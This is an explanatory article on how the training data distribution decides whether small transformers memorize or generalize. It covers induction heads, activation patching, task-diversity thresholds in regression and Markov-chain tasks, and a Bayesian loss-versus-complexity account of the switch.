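# How the training data distribution determines which internal strategy a model adopts

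## Internal strategies and how researchers tell them apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these parameters so that the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Two networks can match every training example and still compute their outputs quite differently. A trained network's internal strategy is the computation it uses to produce its outputs. This strategy depends partly on the network's design and the training procedure, and partly on the data distribution, meaning what the training examples contain and how often each kind occurs. The strategy determines how the network behaves on inputs unlike the training data, and some strategies are much easier than others for a person to find and check.

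Models can reach the same answer by different internal strategies. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 = 2 (addition modulo 12). One model could store all 144 sums and look up the answer. A second could represent the twelve numbers as points on a circle and add by rotating nine steps from the top, then five more, to reach two. A third could find "5 + 9 = 2" in its prompt, apply the rule that order does not matter, and copy the 2. This third strategy is symbolic, meaning that it does not depend on what 5 or 9 stands for and would work equally well on letters.

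Real networks use all of these strategies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that first memorizes the sums in its training set and only later refines a circular representation that also handles sums it never trained on. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports symbolic rules, including the order-swapping one, in networks whose training data gave tokens no fixed meaning.

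Training accuracy doesn't distinguish the three models if every training prompt includes the swapped sum, because all of them score 100%. They differ only on other prompts. The lookup model fails on a sum missing from its table, the symbolic model fails when the prompt holds no useful fact, and both the lookup and circle models fail when letters replace the numbers. Training loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers and which training reduces, doesn't help either. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) includes a simulated network that began to solve unseen sums after about 1,000 steps and formed circles as it did so, while its training loss stayed at exactly zero throughout.

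Models that arrange their inputs in the same circle can still compute the answer differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that start from this arrangement. The "Clock" algorithm works along the circumference and has to multiply its inputs. The "Pizza" algorithm averages the two input points and reads the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the average, which requires only an absolute value instead of multiplication.

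### The parts of a transformer, and one circuit

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. It represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds information to the vector at every position. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives weight to certain earlier positions ("attends" to them) and copies information from them. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits into probabilities.

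A transformer can draw an answer from its parameters or from its prompt. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes in-weights learning as encoding new associations directly in the parameters during training. With in-context learning, the network picks up an association from its prompt and applies it without changing its parameters. The stored table and the circle of the clock example are in-weights strategies, while copying from the swapped sum is an in-context strategy.

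The best understood in-context mechanism is the induction head. Given the sequence A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens, the network has to predict the next token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and writes that token's identity into the current vector. The vector at B now records both that the token is B and that A preceded it.
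2. In a later layer, the induction head works at the final A. It searches the earlier positions for a record that matches the present token, and so finds the position that A preceded.
3. It copies B from that position and raises B's logit.

The circuit needs more than one layer, because B and the final A have nothing in common until the previous-token head has copied information about the first A to B's position. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in a simplified network, training moves the weights along only 19 directions. They observed that only three of these end up mattering: one makes each label attend to the item before it, one matches the query to the right label, and one outputs that label. When they froze the other 16, the circuit still formed, if anything slightly faster.

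*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that following token's logit. The tokens are random so that stored knowledge about which words go together can't help. A common score, used in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) for example, is the head's average attention from a token in the repeated half to the token that followed its first occurrence. Heads that score above 0.3 count as induction heads.

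Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads carry out most in-context learning in large models. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones, where the heads form just as in-context learning suddenly improves. Later experiments in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) suggest that in-context learning depends mainly on a different group, function-vector heads, which encode the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The induction head is therefore a good model of how a circuit (a set of connected parts that together do one identifiable job) can work, but it probably doesn't fully explain in-context learning.

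### Evidence from outputs

The easiest way to identify a strategy is to work out the answers it would give if followed perfectly, using a formula or a short program, and compare them with the network's answers. Todd and colleagues did this for their algebra task, in which each prompt lists facts of the form "xy = z" from a finite group (a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them, such as the hours on a clock under addition). The meanings of the letters change with every prompt. The researchers wrote five programs: one copies an identical earlier fact, one copies the swapped fact, one recognizes the identity element (the group's equivalent of zero), one eliminates impossible answers, and one chains facts together by associativity. Averaged over prompts of different lengths, the programs together solved 90.4% of the training sequences, and the network solved 92.4%.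 On harder sequences with nothing to copy, the programs solved 84.7% and the network 87.3%.

Matching totals are weak evidence that the explanation is nearly complete, because several strategies often give the same answer to the same question. Suppose the prompt ends in "dp =" and contains both "dp = p" and "dc = c". The network could copy the p, or it could infer from "dc = c" that d is the identity, so dp must be p.

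Researchers therefore build inputs on which the candidate strategies give different results. Todd and colleagues removed the facts that would allow copying and left only those that a particular rule needs. With 50 facts in the prompt, the network correctly answered 98% of the sequences that required swapped copying, 99% of those that required the identity rule and 97% of those that required elimination, but only 60.2% of those that required associativity. The associativity program accounted for 16.9 points of the 84.7% on the harder sequences. If the network also solves only about 60% of those cases, then about nine points of its accuracy come from a source that none of the programs captures, rather than the 2.6 points that the earlier totals suggest.

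Targeted inputs can rule out a candidate strategy, which comparing averages seldom does. However, they distinguish only between strategies that someone has already thought of, and they do not show which parts of the network implement the strategy.

### Evidence from interventions

To test which strategy a model uses, researchers change the inside of the network and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The bluntest causal intervention is ablation, which removes a part. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) sets to zero the output of the 2% most induction-like heads in each layer and, as a control, does the same to an equal number of random heads, since damage of any kind may lower performance. The way a model fails can be as informative as the size of the drop. When Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, ablated the heads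 that copy single tokens, language models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise repeat word for word. Another set of heads, which copies whole words by meaning, was still working.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values, or activations, with the corresponding value from a different run. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both prompts and saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation swapped for its Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the output moves toward "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two cases.

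The size of the shift is the indirect effect. For head *h* in layer *l*, Todd and colleagues compute

$$\text{IE}(l,h) = P(\text{target} \mid \text{corrupt run with the head's clean activation}) - P(\text{target} \mid \text{corrupt run})$$

where the clean prompt contains the fact that the strategy needs and the corrupt prompt does not. They average this over many pairs of prompts. For verbatim copying, one head had an average effect of 0.91 and no other head exceeded 0.08. In other words, transplanting the output of that single head was almost enough to produce the right answer in a prompt that offered nothing to copy. The same head had an effect of 0.48 for swapped copying. When the researchers planted a duplicate fact with a wrong answer, the head promoted the wrong answer as well, as a copying mechanism should.

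A large effect like this is strong evidence that a part matters, but a small effect is much harder to interpret. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result depends on the direction of the patch. The experiments used GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", where the answer is "Mary". One head that copies the right name has an effect of 2.575 logits when its clean activation is patched into a corrupted run, but corrupting the same head in a clean run has an effect of only 0.294. The gap of 2.281 is an interaction, meaning that the head's contribution depends on what the rest of the network is doing. The model also has backup heads. One of them has an effect of just 0.05 in the intact model, so ranking heads by single patches would miss it, but its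 effect rises to 0.31 once the main name-copying heads are removed.

Patching heads one at a time cannot distinguish between some mechanisms. Suppose head A feeds head B, and let the numbers *a* and *b* summarize their outputs. Patching A makes B recompute, in the simplest case along the line *b* = *ma* + *c*, while patching B leaves A at its original value *a*₀. The product (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *ma* − *c*) is zero in both experiments, so adding any multiple of it to a proposed mechanism does not change the mechanism's predictions for them. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, looked for this term in 185 runs on three language models. In 171 of them, patching both sites together made its mean-square effect more than ten times as large. The problem is not always serious, since on one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, changing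 the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% in the median run.

A more basic limit is that an intervention can evidently rule out a proposed strategy more firmly than it can show that no other strategy fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could test every candidate explanation. One task was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different circuits reproduced the network's outputs without error, and more than one algorithm passed the causal tests with a perfect score. Large models are too big to check exhaustively, so nobody knows how often several explanations fit equally well there.

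### When memorizers look like abstract learners

Interventions are laborious, and many researchers rely on learning curves instead. They record a model's outputs during training and infer its strategy from the order in which its abilities appear. A dispute about verbs shows that this inference can be badly wrong.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, asked whether GPT-2 small learns classes of verbs before it learns how individual verbs are used. They recorded which words the model predicted after phrases such as "gave … to the" and "went to the" at hundreds of points in training. They compared the predictions for different verbs by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Predictions for verbs of giving and verbs of motion began to differ about 50 steps before predictions for verbs within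 either class did. For two other classes, both changes began together. A baseline that only counted which words occur with each verb showed the opposite order, and Jian and Manning concluded that the model is biased toward abstraction.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, a paper from August 2026, tested that inference on simulated learners that cannot form abstractions at all. Each learner stores every verb separately, and what it observes about "give" has no influence on its estimate for "sell". After *n* observations of verb *v*, its estimate for token *t* is

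$$\hat{P}_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}_v(t) + k}{n + kV}$$

where *V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000 tokens, and *k* is an imaginary count that every token receives before any data arrive. A small *k* makes the learner jumpy. With *k* = 0.001, a single observation puts about half of all probability on the one token observed, so two verbs of the same class look very different after one observation each. With *k* = 1, the same observation raises the token's probability from 0.001 to about 0.002, and the verbs still look almost alike.

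The input contains the class structure. Every verb has 50 preferred tokens, some shared with all verbs, some shared only with its class, and the rest mostly its own. In one setting, two verbs of the same class share 35 of the 50, while verbs of different classes share 10. Two verbs of the same class therefore drift in similar directions as data accumulate, even though each is learned separately.

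Which distinction is learned first also depends on the criteria for "learned". Houghton and Kapatsinski count the classes as separate once at least 10% of verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances are. They count individual verbs as distinct only once the average divergence within a class exceeds 0.01. In a cautious learner, all distances grow slowly from zero, so verbs can be closer to their own class long before any distance is large, and the class difference meets its criterion first. In a jumpy learner, random early changes push the verbs past the 0.01 threshold at once, before the class difference can be distinguished from noise.

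| *k* | Classes first | Individual verbs first | Same checkpoint | Neither detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

A version with no sampling noise, which moves smoothly from uniform guesses to each verb's true distribution, put classes first in 85% of runs. The statistics of the input matter as much as the learner. With *k* fixed at 0.5 and a medium spread in how strongly verbs prefer their tokens, classes came first in 2% of runs when 5 of the 50 preferred tokens were specific to the class, and in 52% when 15 were. Unequal verb frequencies moved the crossover from around *k* = 0.5 to somewhere between 3 and 5. The same memorizer can therefore look like an abstract learner or a memorizer, depending on the data set.

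None of this proves that GPT-2 memorizes its verbs. The simulated distributions are artificial and cover two verb classes rather than four. The values of *k* do not carry over to Jian and Manning's counting baseline, because the pull toward uniform guesses depends on *k* times the vocabulary size, and GPT-2's vocabulary is about fifty times larger. Jian and Manning also found that the probabilities of particular nouns rose and fell together across a whole verb class early in training, which the simulations do not address. Still, their central evidence was the order of the two onsets, and a learner with no verb classes can produce that order.

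An experiment on the learner itself could reveal more. New evidence about "give" would not change how a pure memorizer treats "sell", but it should change how a network treats both verbs if it represents them jointly. Houghton and Kapatsinski would not take a change in both verbs as proof of abstraction. They argue that a network that spreads its knowledge over shared parameters pools some information between similar words anyway, and that there may be no clear line between what it has stored about one verb and what it has learned about the class.

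## How many tasks the data contain: recalling known tasks or inferring new ones

The dispute about verbs is hard to settle partly because nobody has an exact description of the process that produced GPT-2's training text. Many researchers avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves. They draw tasks at random, each a rule or source that can produce sequences, and train a transformer only on sequences from those tasks. The number of distinct tasks, *K*, is the task diversity of the data. The network can learn the *K* tasks and recall the one that fits the prompt, or it can learn to infer any task of the same kind from the prompt. Because the researchers know how the data were made, they can calculate the output of a perfect version of either strategy.

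### Two ideal predictors

Suppose each task is an urn of red and blue balls. A sequence is a series of draws from one urn, with replacement. The network sees the draws so far and has to give the probability that the next ball is red.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define two ideal predictors for tasks of this kind. The memorizing predictor knows the *K* training tasks and considers no others. It works out how probable each one is in light of the sequence *s*, and averages their answers with those probabilities as weights:

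$$M(x \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(w_i \mid s)\, p(x \mid w_i), \qquad p(w_i \mid s) = \frac{p(s \mid w_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p(s \mid w_j)}$$

Here *x* is a possible next item and *w*ᵢ describes training task *i* (for an urn, its share of red balls). The generalizing predictor does the same for every task that the researchers could have drawn:

$$G(x \mid s) = \int p(w \mid s)\, p(x \mid w)\, dw, \qquad p(w \mid s) \propto p(s \mid w)\, p(w)$$

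where *p*(*w*) is the distribution from which the tasks came. Both predictors follow Bayes' rule, and they differ only in their prior, meaning the tasks they consider possible before any evidence arrives. If every share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the integral reduces to a count. After *n* draws, the generalizing predictor gives red a probability of (number of reds + 1)/(*n* + 2).

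Suppose there are two training urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 20%, and the draws are red, red, blue. The 90% urn produces this sequence with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the 20% urn with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The weights are therefore 0.72 and 0.28, and the memorizing predictor gives red a probability of 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.70. The generalizing predictor gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

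Memorizing works better as long as the sequences come from the training urns. After nine red balls and one blue from the 90% urn, the memorizing predictor gives a probability of 0.90 that the next ball is red, while the generalizing predictor gives 10/12, or 0.83.

The memorizing predictor fails on a new urn with 50% red balls. One red and one blue draw have probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under the 20% urn and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the 90% urn, so each such pair multiplies the odds in favor of the 20% urn by 1.78. After ten red and ten blue draws, the 20% urn has 99.7% of the weight, and the predictor gives red a probability of about 0.2. Further draws tend to increase the weight on this wrong urn. From the same twenty draws, the generalizing predictor gives 11/22 = 0.50.

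Both predictors use the prompt. The memorizing predictor needs it to identify the urn and takes everything else from what it has stored, so it mixes in-context and in-weights learning.

The two predictors also become more alike as *K* grows, because a new urn will probably be close to one of the thousands of training urns. So a network that handles new urns well after training on very many might still be memorizing. A better test is whether it handles new tasks better than a perfect memorizer of the same *K* tasks would.

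### The threshold in linear regression

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a vector *w* of eight hidden numbers. An example consisted of eight random inputs *x* and one output *y*, which was the sum of the inputs weighted by *w*, plus noise with variance σ² = 0.25. The prompt held up to 16 examples of the same task, and the network predicted each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew *K* vectors from a normal distribution and reused them throughout training, but drew new inputs and noise for every sequence. Their main transformer had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences.

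The memorizing predictor for this problem averages the *K* training vectors and gives more weight to vectors that fit the examples in the prompt:

$$\text{weight of } w_i \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}(y_j - w_i^{\top} x_j)^2\Big)$$

The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while pulling the estimate toward zero:

$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y$$

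where the rows of *X* are the inputs in the prompt, *y* holds their outputs and *I* is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula at all.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network performed like the memorizing predictor, very well on training tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression much faster than the memorizing predictor did. With 32,768 tasks, it matched ridge regression even on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, where the memorizing predictor still did worse.

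This gradual drift doesn't by itself establish a threshold. Raventós and colleagues found one by training on more sequences from the same tasks. More training on a fixed set of tasks should presumably favor memorizing, and with up to 16,384 (2¹⁴) tasks it did make the network less like ridge regression. With 32,768 (2¹⁵) or more, it made the network more like ridge regression. The crossover fell between these two numbers whether the researchers enlarged the batches or trained for more steps, and they call it the task-diversity threshold.

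Above the threshold, the network's training loss was higher than a perfect memorizer's would have been, so its strategy was not the best one for its training data. The researchers tested whether the network had memorized the tasks but could store them only imprecisely, and whether this imprecision helped with new tasks. They built a blurred memorizer, which replaces each stored vector with a small cloud of vectors around it, and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed it, so imprecise storage of this kind doesn't explain the result.

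The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer with four layers, it lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. When the researchers raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶. The number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors grows much faster, exponentially with the dimension. The networks evidently learned to solve new problems after training on far fewer tasks than it would take to cover that space.

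### The same shift in other kinds of task

Wurgaft and colleagues looked for the same shift with urns, linear regression and classification, using between 4 and 4,096 tasks. In the classification problem, the prompt lists noisy items labeled 0 or 1 and ends with another noisy version of one of them. The memorizing predictor compares this last item with its stored training items and does not use the rest of the prompt. The generalizing predictor compares it with the items in the prompt and gives more weight to the labels of the most similar ones. In this problem, unlike with urns, the choice is between in-weights and in-context learning.

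They placed each network on a scale between the two predictors:

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h, G) - d(h, M)}{d(G, M)}\right)$$

where *h* stands for the network's outputs and *d* measures how far apart two sets of outputs are. A network that answers exactly like the generalizing predictor scores 0, and one that answers exactly like the memorizing predictor scores 1. In all three problems, networks moved from near 1 toward 0 as the number of tasks rose and the amount of training stayed the same. The researchers also varied the length of the prompt, the dimension of the tasks and the width of the network, and the shift appeared consistently. The urn network had only one layer, too few for an induction head, so the shift can't depend on that circuit.

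Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about what happens above the threshold. In some of their runs with 256 or 512 tasks, networks that still generalized after 100,000 steps were approaching both predictors, but the memorizing one faster. They suspect that much longer training would turn these networks into memorizers. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller network for two million steps without seeing the threshold move, but they judged this only by the distance to ridge regression. The results don't directly contradict each other, because the two groups used different networks and numbers of tasks. But they do mean that the location of a threshold can depend on how long researchers train a network and which distance they measure.

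Mathematical models simple enough to solve show a similar division. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training loss falls steadily regardless of the number of tasks, but test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls when there are many. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a task-diversity threshold for synthetic documents generated from hidden topics. Kinds of diversity other than the number of tasks also matter. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure of diversity for linear functions in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and found a similar switch from a specialized to a general solution.

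### Four strategies for Markov chains

These comparisons show what a network computes, but not how. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, also traced the circuits. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities, one for each pair of current and next states. The researchers drew *K* tables at random and trained a transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. For their main comparison, they varied *K* from 8 to 1,024 and trained each network for a million steps.

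Here the network can memorize or generalize, as with urns, and in either case it can use the frequencies of single states or of neighboring pairs. Gibson and colleagues call the four resulting strategies 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 1-Mem and 2-Mem, where 1 stands for single states and 2 for pairs.

A smaller example with two states, A and B, shows how they differ. Suppose the training data contain two chains, one that switches state 90% of the time and one that stays in the same state 90% of the time. The prompt is A B A B A B A.

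| Strategy | What it does with the prompt | Probability of B next |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Counts how often B occurs | (3 + 1)/(7 + 2) = 0.44 |
| 2-Gen | Counts how often B followed A | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80 |
| 1-Mem | Identifies the chain from the frequencies of single states, then uses its stored probabilities | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Identifies the chain from the pairs, then uses its stored probabilities | 0.90 |

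1-Mem cannot distinguish the two chains because both spend half their time in each state. It therefore weights them equally and averages their switch probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, to get 0.5. 2-Mem strongly favors the switching chain because the prompt contains six switches in a row, which have probability 0.9⁶ under that chain and 0.1⁶ under the other.

With ten states, the two strategies that use pairs have these formulas:

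$$\text{2-Gen: } \frac{m_{\mu\tau} + 1}{n_\mu + 10} \qquad\qquad \text{2-Mem: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid s)\, T^{(k)}_{\mu\tau}$$

The current state is μ, and τ is a candidate for the next state. Earlier in the prompt, μ occurs *n*_μ times and is followed by τ *m*_μτ times. *T*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the stored table of chain *k*, and *p*(*k* | *s*) is the probability that chain *k* generated the prompt, based on the prompt's pairs of states.

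If the sequences come from training chains, 2-Mem needs much less evidence than 2-Gen. With 128 chains, Gibson and colleagues calculate that 2-Mem approaches its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen becomes comparable only after about 10,000. This makes sense because every pair of consecutive states in the prompt helps identify the chain, but only pairs that begin with the current state help estimate what follows it. In a prompt of 256 states, an average state occurs about 25 times, which is not much data for estimating ten probabilities.

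Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions with all four strategies throughout training, on sequences from both training chains and new ones. Each network almost always closely resembled one of the four, and each strategy held over a continuous range of training times and numbers of chains, which they call a phase. Nearly all networks started with 1-Gen. With few chains, a network then moved to 1-Mem and gradually to 2-Mem. With many chains, it switched abruptly to 2-Gen. With an intermediate number, networks reached 2-Gen but later switched to 2-Mem, an example of transience. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already described these four phases, though not the circuits, so two separate studies have found the pattern.

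### The circuit behind each strategy

Each layer of the network had an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position without using the other positions. To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a graph with 23 connections between its parts. They cut one connection at a time, by replacing the vector it carried with that vector's average over 512 sequences, and measured how much the predictions changed. They then cut all but the important connections at once to see whether the remaining circuit still worked. For three of the four circuits, they added or removed one or two connections after further tests.

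1-Gen and 1-Mem, which use single states, have simple circuits. In 1-Gen, the first attention block attends about equally to every position, so its output represents the frequencies of the states in the prompt. The first MLP turns these frequencies into a prediction, and the current state has almost no influence on it. 1-Mem computes the same frequencies, but the two MLPs combine them with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities of the matching chain.

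2-Gen uses a statistical induction head. Like an ordinary induction head, it records the previous state at each position and finds the records that match the current state, but it averages over all the matches instead of copying from one. If B followed A seven times and C followed A three times, then when the current state is A, the output contains B and C in a ratio of seven to three. These are the frequencies 2-Gen needs. In the trained network, much of this information also passed through the first MLP, although an induction head doesn't strictly need one.

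The circuit for 2-Mem, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, has an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder:

1. The first attention block again brings in the previous state, and the first MLP encodes each neighboring pair as a vector, λ.
2. The second attention block spreads its attention over the whole prompt and averages these vectors. The average, φ, is the task vector, a compact record of which chain the prompt seems to come from.
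3. The second MLP receives the task vector and the current state, and decodes them into the probabilities for the next state.

In symbols,

$$\varphi_n = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n)$$

where *s*ᵢ is the state at position *i*, ψ is the decoder and π̂ₙ is the predicted distribution.

The encoder has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were a vector for its first state plus a vector for its second, the pairs AB and BA would have the same average as AA and BB. The average would show how often each state occurs but not which state follows which. An attention block can only form weighted sums of this kind, so the circuit needs the MLP.

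Both circuits for pairs therefore start by linking each state to the one before it, but differ in the second attention block. The statistical induction head attends to a few matching positions and takes the transition frequencies from the prompt. The task recognition head attends to all positions, uses the prompt only to identify the chain, and takes the transition probabilities from the network's parameters. This difference is visible in the attention patterns, so detecting it doesn't require measuring how well the network predicts.

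Attention patterns alone don't establish that the network uses the task vector, so Gibson and colleagues tested this by patching. They ran a network trained on 128 chains on a sequence from one chain, A, and saved the output of the second attention block. They then ran the network on a sequence from another chain, B, and replaced that block's output with the saved one. The network now predicted as if the sequence came from chain A, but still used the current state of the sequence from chain B. If that state was 7, for example, the network predicted what chain A does after state 7. Swapping the two chains gave the corresponding result. Patching the output of the first attention block in 1-Mem also worked.

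The patching test shows that the vector carries the information about the task, but not in what form, because a vector that listed the first sequence's transition frequencies could have had the same effect. The researchers trained linear decoders to read either the chain's identity or the transition frequencies from the task vector. For comparison, they built vectors optimized to carry one or the other. When the number of chains was small enough for the size of the vector, the decoders recovered the chain's identity better from the network's vectors than from vectors optimized to carry frequencies, and they never recovered the frequencies better from the network's vectors than from vectors optimized to carry identity. This suggests that the network was recognizing stored chains.

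Gibson and colleagues traced the 2-Mem circuit in a network with 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the reduced circuit no longer reproduced the network's predictions well, and they had to restore many more connections to recover its performance. Patching the task vector still worked in these networks, so the central part of the account seems to hold, but the full computation is more complicated than the three steps.

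A task recognition head can also generalize. The researchers built a reduced network that had this circuit and could not form an induction head. When trained on few chains, it memorized them, even when its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. With a very large number of chains and a task vector of about that size, its performance approached that of 2-Gen on both training and new chains. Finding an encoder, a pooling step and a decoder in a network therefore does not show that it memorizes, since this architecture did either depending on the number of tasks in the data.

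### Where the boundaries lie

Gibson and colleagues estimate two boundaries. One is at about 94 chains, below which the network goes from 1-Gen to memorizing without forming a statistical induction head. They located this boundary with an attention score like the one for ordinary induction heads, and counted the head as formed once the score exceeded 0.45. The transition is sharp, but close to the boundary the data distribution doesn't determine the strategy on its own. When they trained 64 networks on 94 chains with different random starting parameters, some formed the head early and the others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

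The upper boundary, extrapolated to be about 7,000 chains, is the point beyond which a network should keep 2-Gen however long it trains. The researchers measured how long networks took, after reaching 2-Gen, to achieve a training loss lower than 2-Gen allows, which requires some memorizing. This delay grew rapidly with the number of chains, and a curve fitted to it goes to infinity near 7,000 chains. A separate estimate used the share of chains that a network memorizes. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell in a straight line that would reach zero at around 5,000. The two estimates agree fairly well for extrapolations. They also imply that between the boundaries, a fully trained network may have memorized only some of its training chains.

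Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary to a race between circuits and think the upper one probably comes from limited capacity. The values of 94 and 7,000 chains are specific to this setup, with its ten states, two layers and 64-dimensional vectors. The four phases persisted when the researchers changed the architecture and the data in various ways, except that a one-layer network never developed the two strategies that use pairs. But *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* reports that the critical number of chains shifts with model size. The values are also hard to compare with the threshold of 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ tasks in linear regression, which Raventós and colleagues defined as the point where further training stops favoring memorization. That definition is closer to the boundary at 7,000 chains than to the one at 94.

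## Why the switch is sharp and sometimes reverses

A small change in the number of tasks can switch a network from memorizing to generalizing, and a network that already generalizes can start memorizing if training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both by a trade-off between how well a strategy fits the data and how complex it is. Their account is an alternative to the race between circuits and the storage limit that Gibson and colleagues propose.

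### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a slow accumulation of evidence for one of the two ideal predictors. At any point in training, they model the network's output as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor *M* and the generalizing predictor *G*:

$$h = \sigma(\eta)\,M + (1 - \sigma(\eta))\,G, \qquad \sigma(\eta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$$

The number η is the logarithm of the posterior odds, meaning how many times more probable *M* is than *G* after training so far. At η = 0 the two have equal weight. Its formula is

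$$\eta(N, K) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(K) \;-\; \ln 2\,\big(C_M(K)^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\big)$$

where *N* is the number of training steps, *K* is the number of tasks and Δ*L* is the amount by which the memorizing predictor's average loss on the training data is lower. *C*_M and *C*_G are the complexities of the two predictors. In theory, the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with four standard compression programs and took the smallest result.

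The formula has three free parameters. α discounts later training steps, because networks learn less from each successive one. β controls how heavily the network penalizes complexity, and γ scales the evidence from the data.

More training raises only the first term, so it favors memorizing. Adding tasks favors generalizing, because the memorizing predictor has to store every task and so becomes more complex. Its advantage in loss also eventually shrinks, because the two predictors become more alike.

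An example with invented numbers illustrates why the switch is sharp. Let α = 0.5, γ = 1 and Δ*L* = 0.02, and let the whole complexity term be 20. The two terms are equal when √*N* × 0.02 = 20, which is after one million steps. At 810,000 steps, η is −2 and memorizing has 12% of the weight. At 1.21 million steps, η is 2 and memorizing has 88%. If additional tasks double the complexity term and halve Δ*L*, the crossover comes after 16 million steps instead. Researchers who stop training at two million steps will then see a memorizer in the first case and what looks like a stable generalizer in the second.

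Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three parameters to the outputs of trained networks, using 80% of the combinations of task number and training length and keeping the rest for testing. They fitted 72 settings separately, with 11 training runs in each. The settings differed in the problem, prompt length, task dimension or network width. The formula never used the networks' weights. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in the networks' outputs for linear regression, agreed with 92% of their answers in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their outputs for urns. The predicted weight on memorizing also correlated at 0.98 or more with the networks' measured position between the two predictors, a measurement the researchers had not used for fitting.

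The fit is impressive for three parameters, but it covers only sequences from training tasks. It also leaves out the first part of training, because the formula would otherwise describe an untrained network as a perfect generalizer. In three classification settings, the compressed sizes gave the wrong balance, so the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five. Networks trained at a constant learning rate (the size of each parameter update) often stopped partway toward memorizing, although the formula predicts they will memorize fully. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought them closer to the prediction, but in one regression setting this worked with 500 warm-up steps and failed with 5,000.

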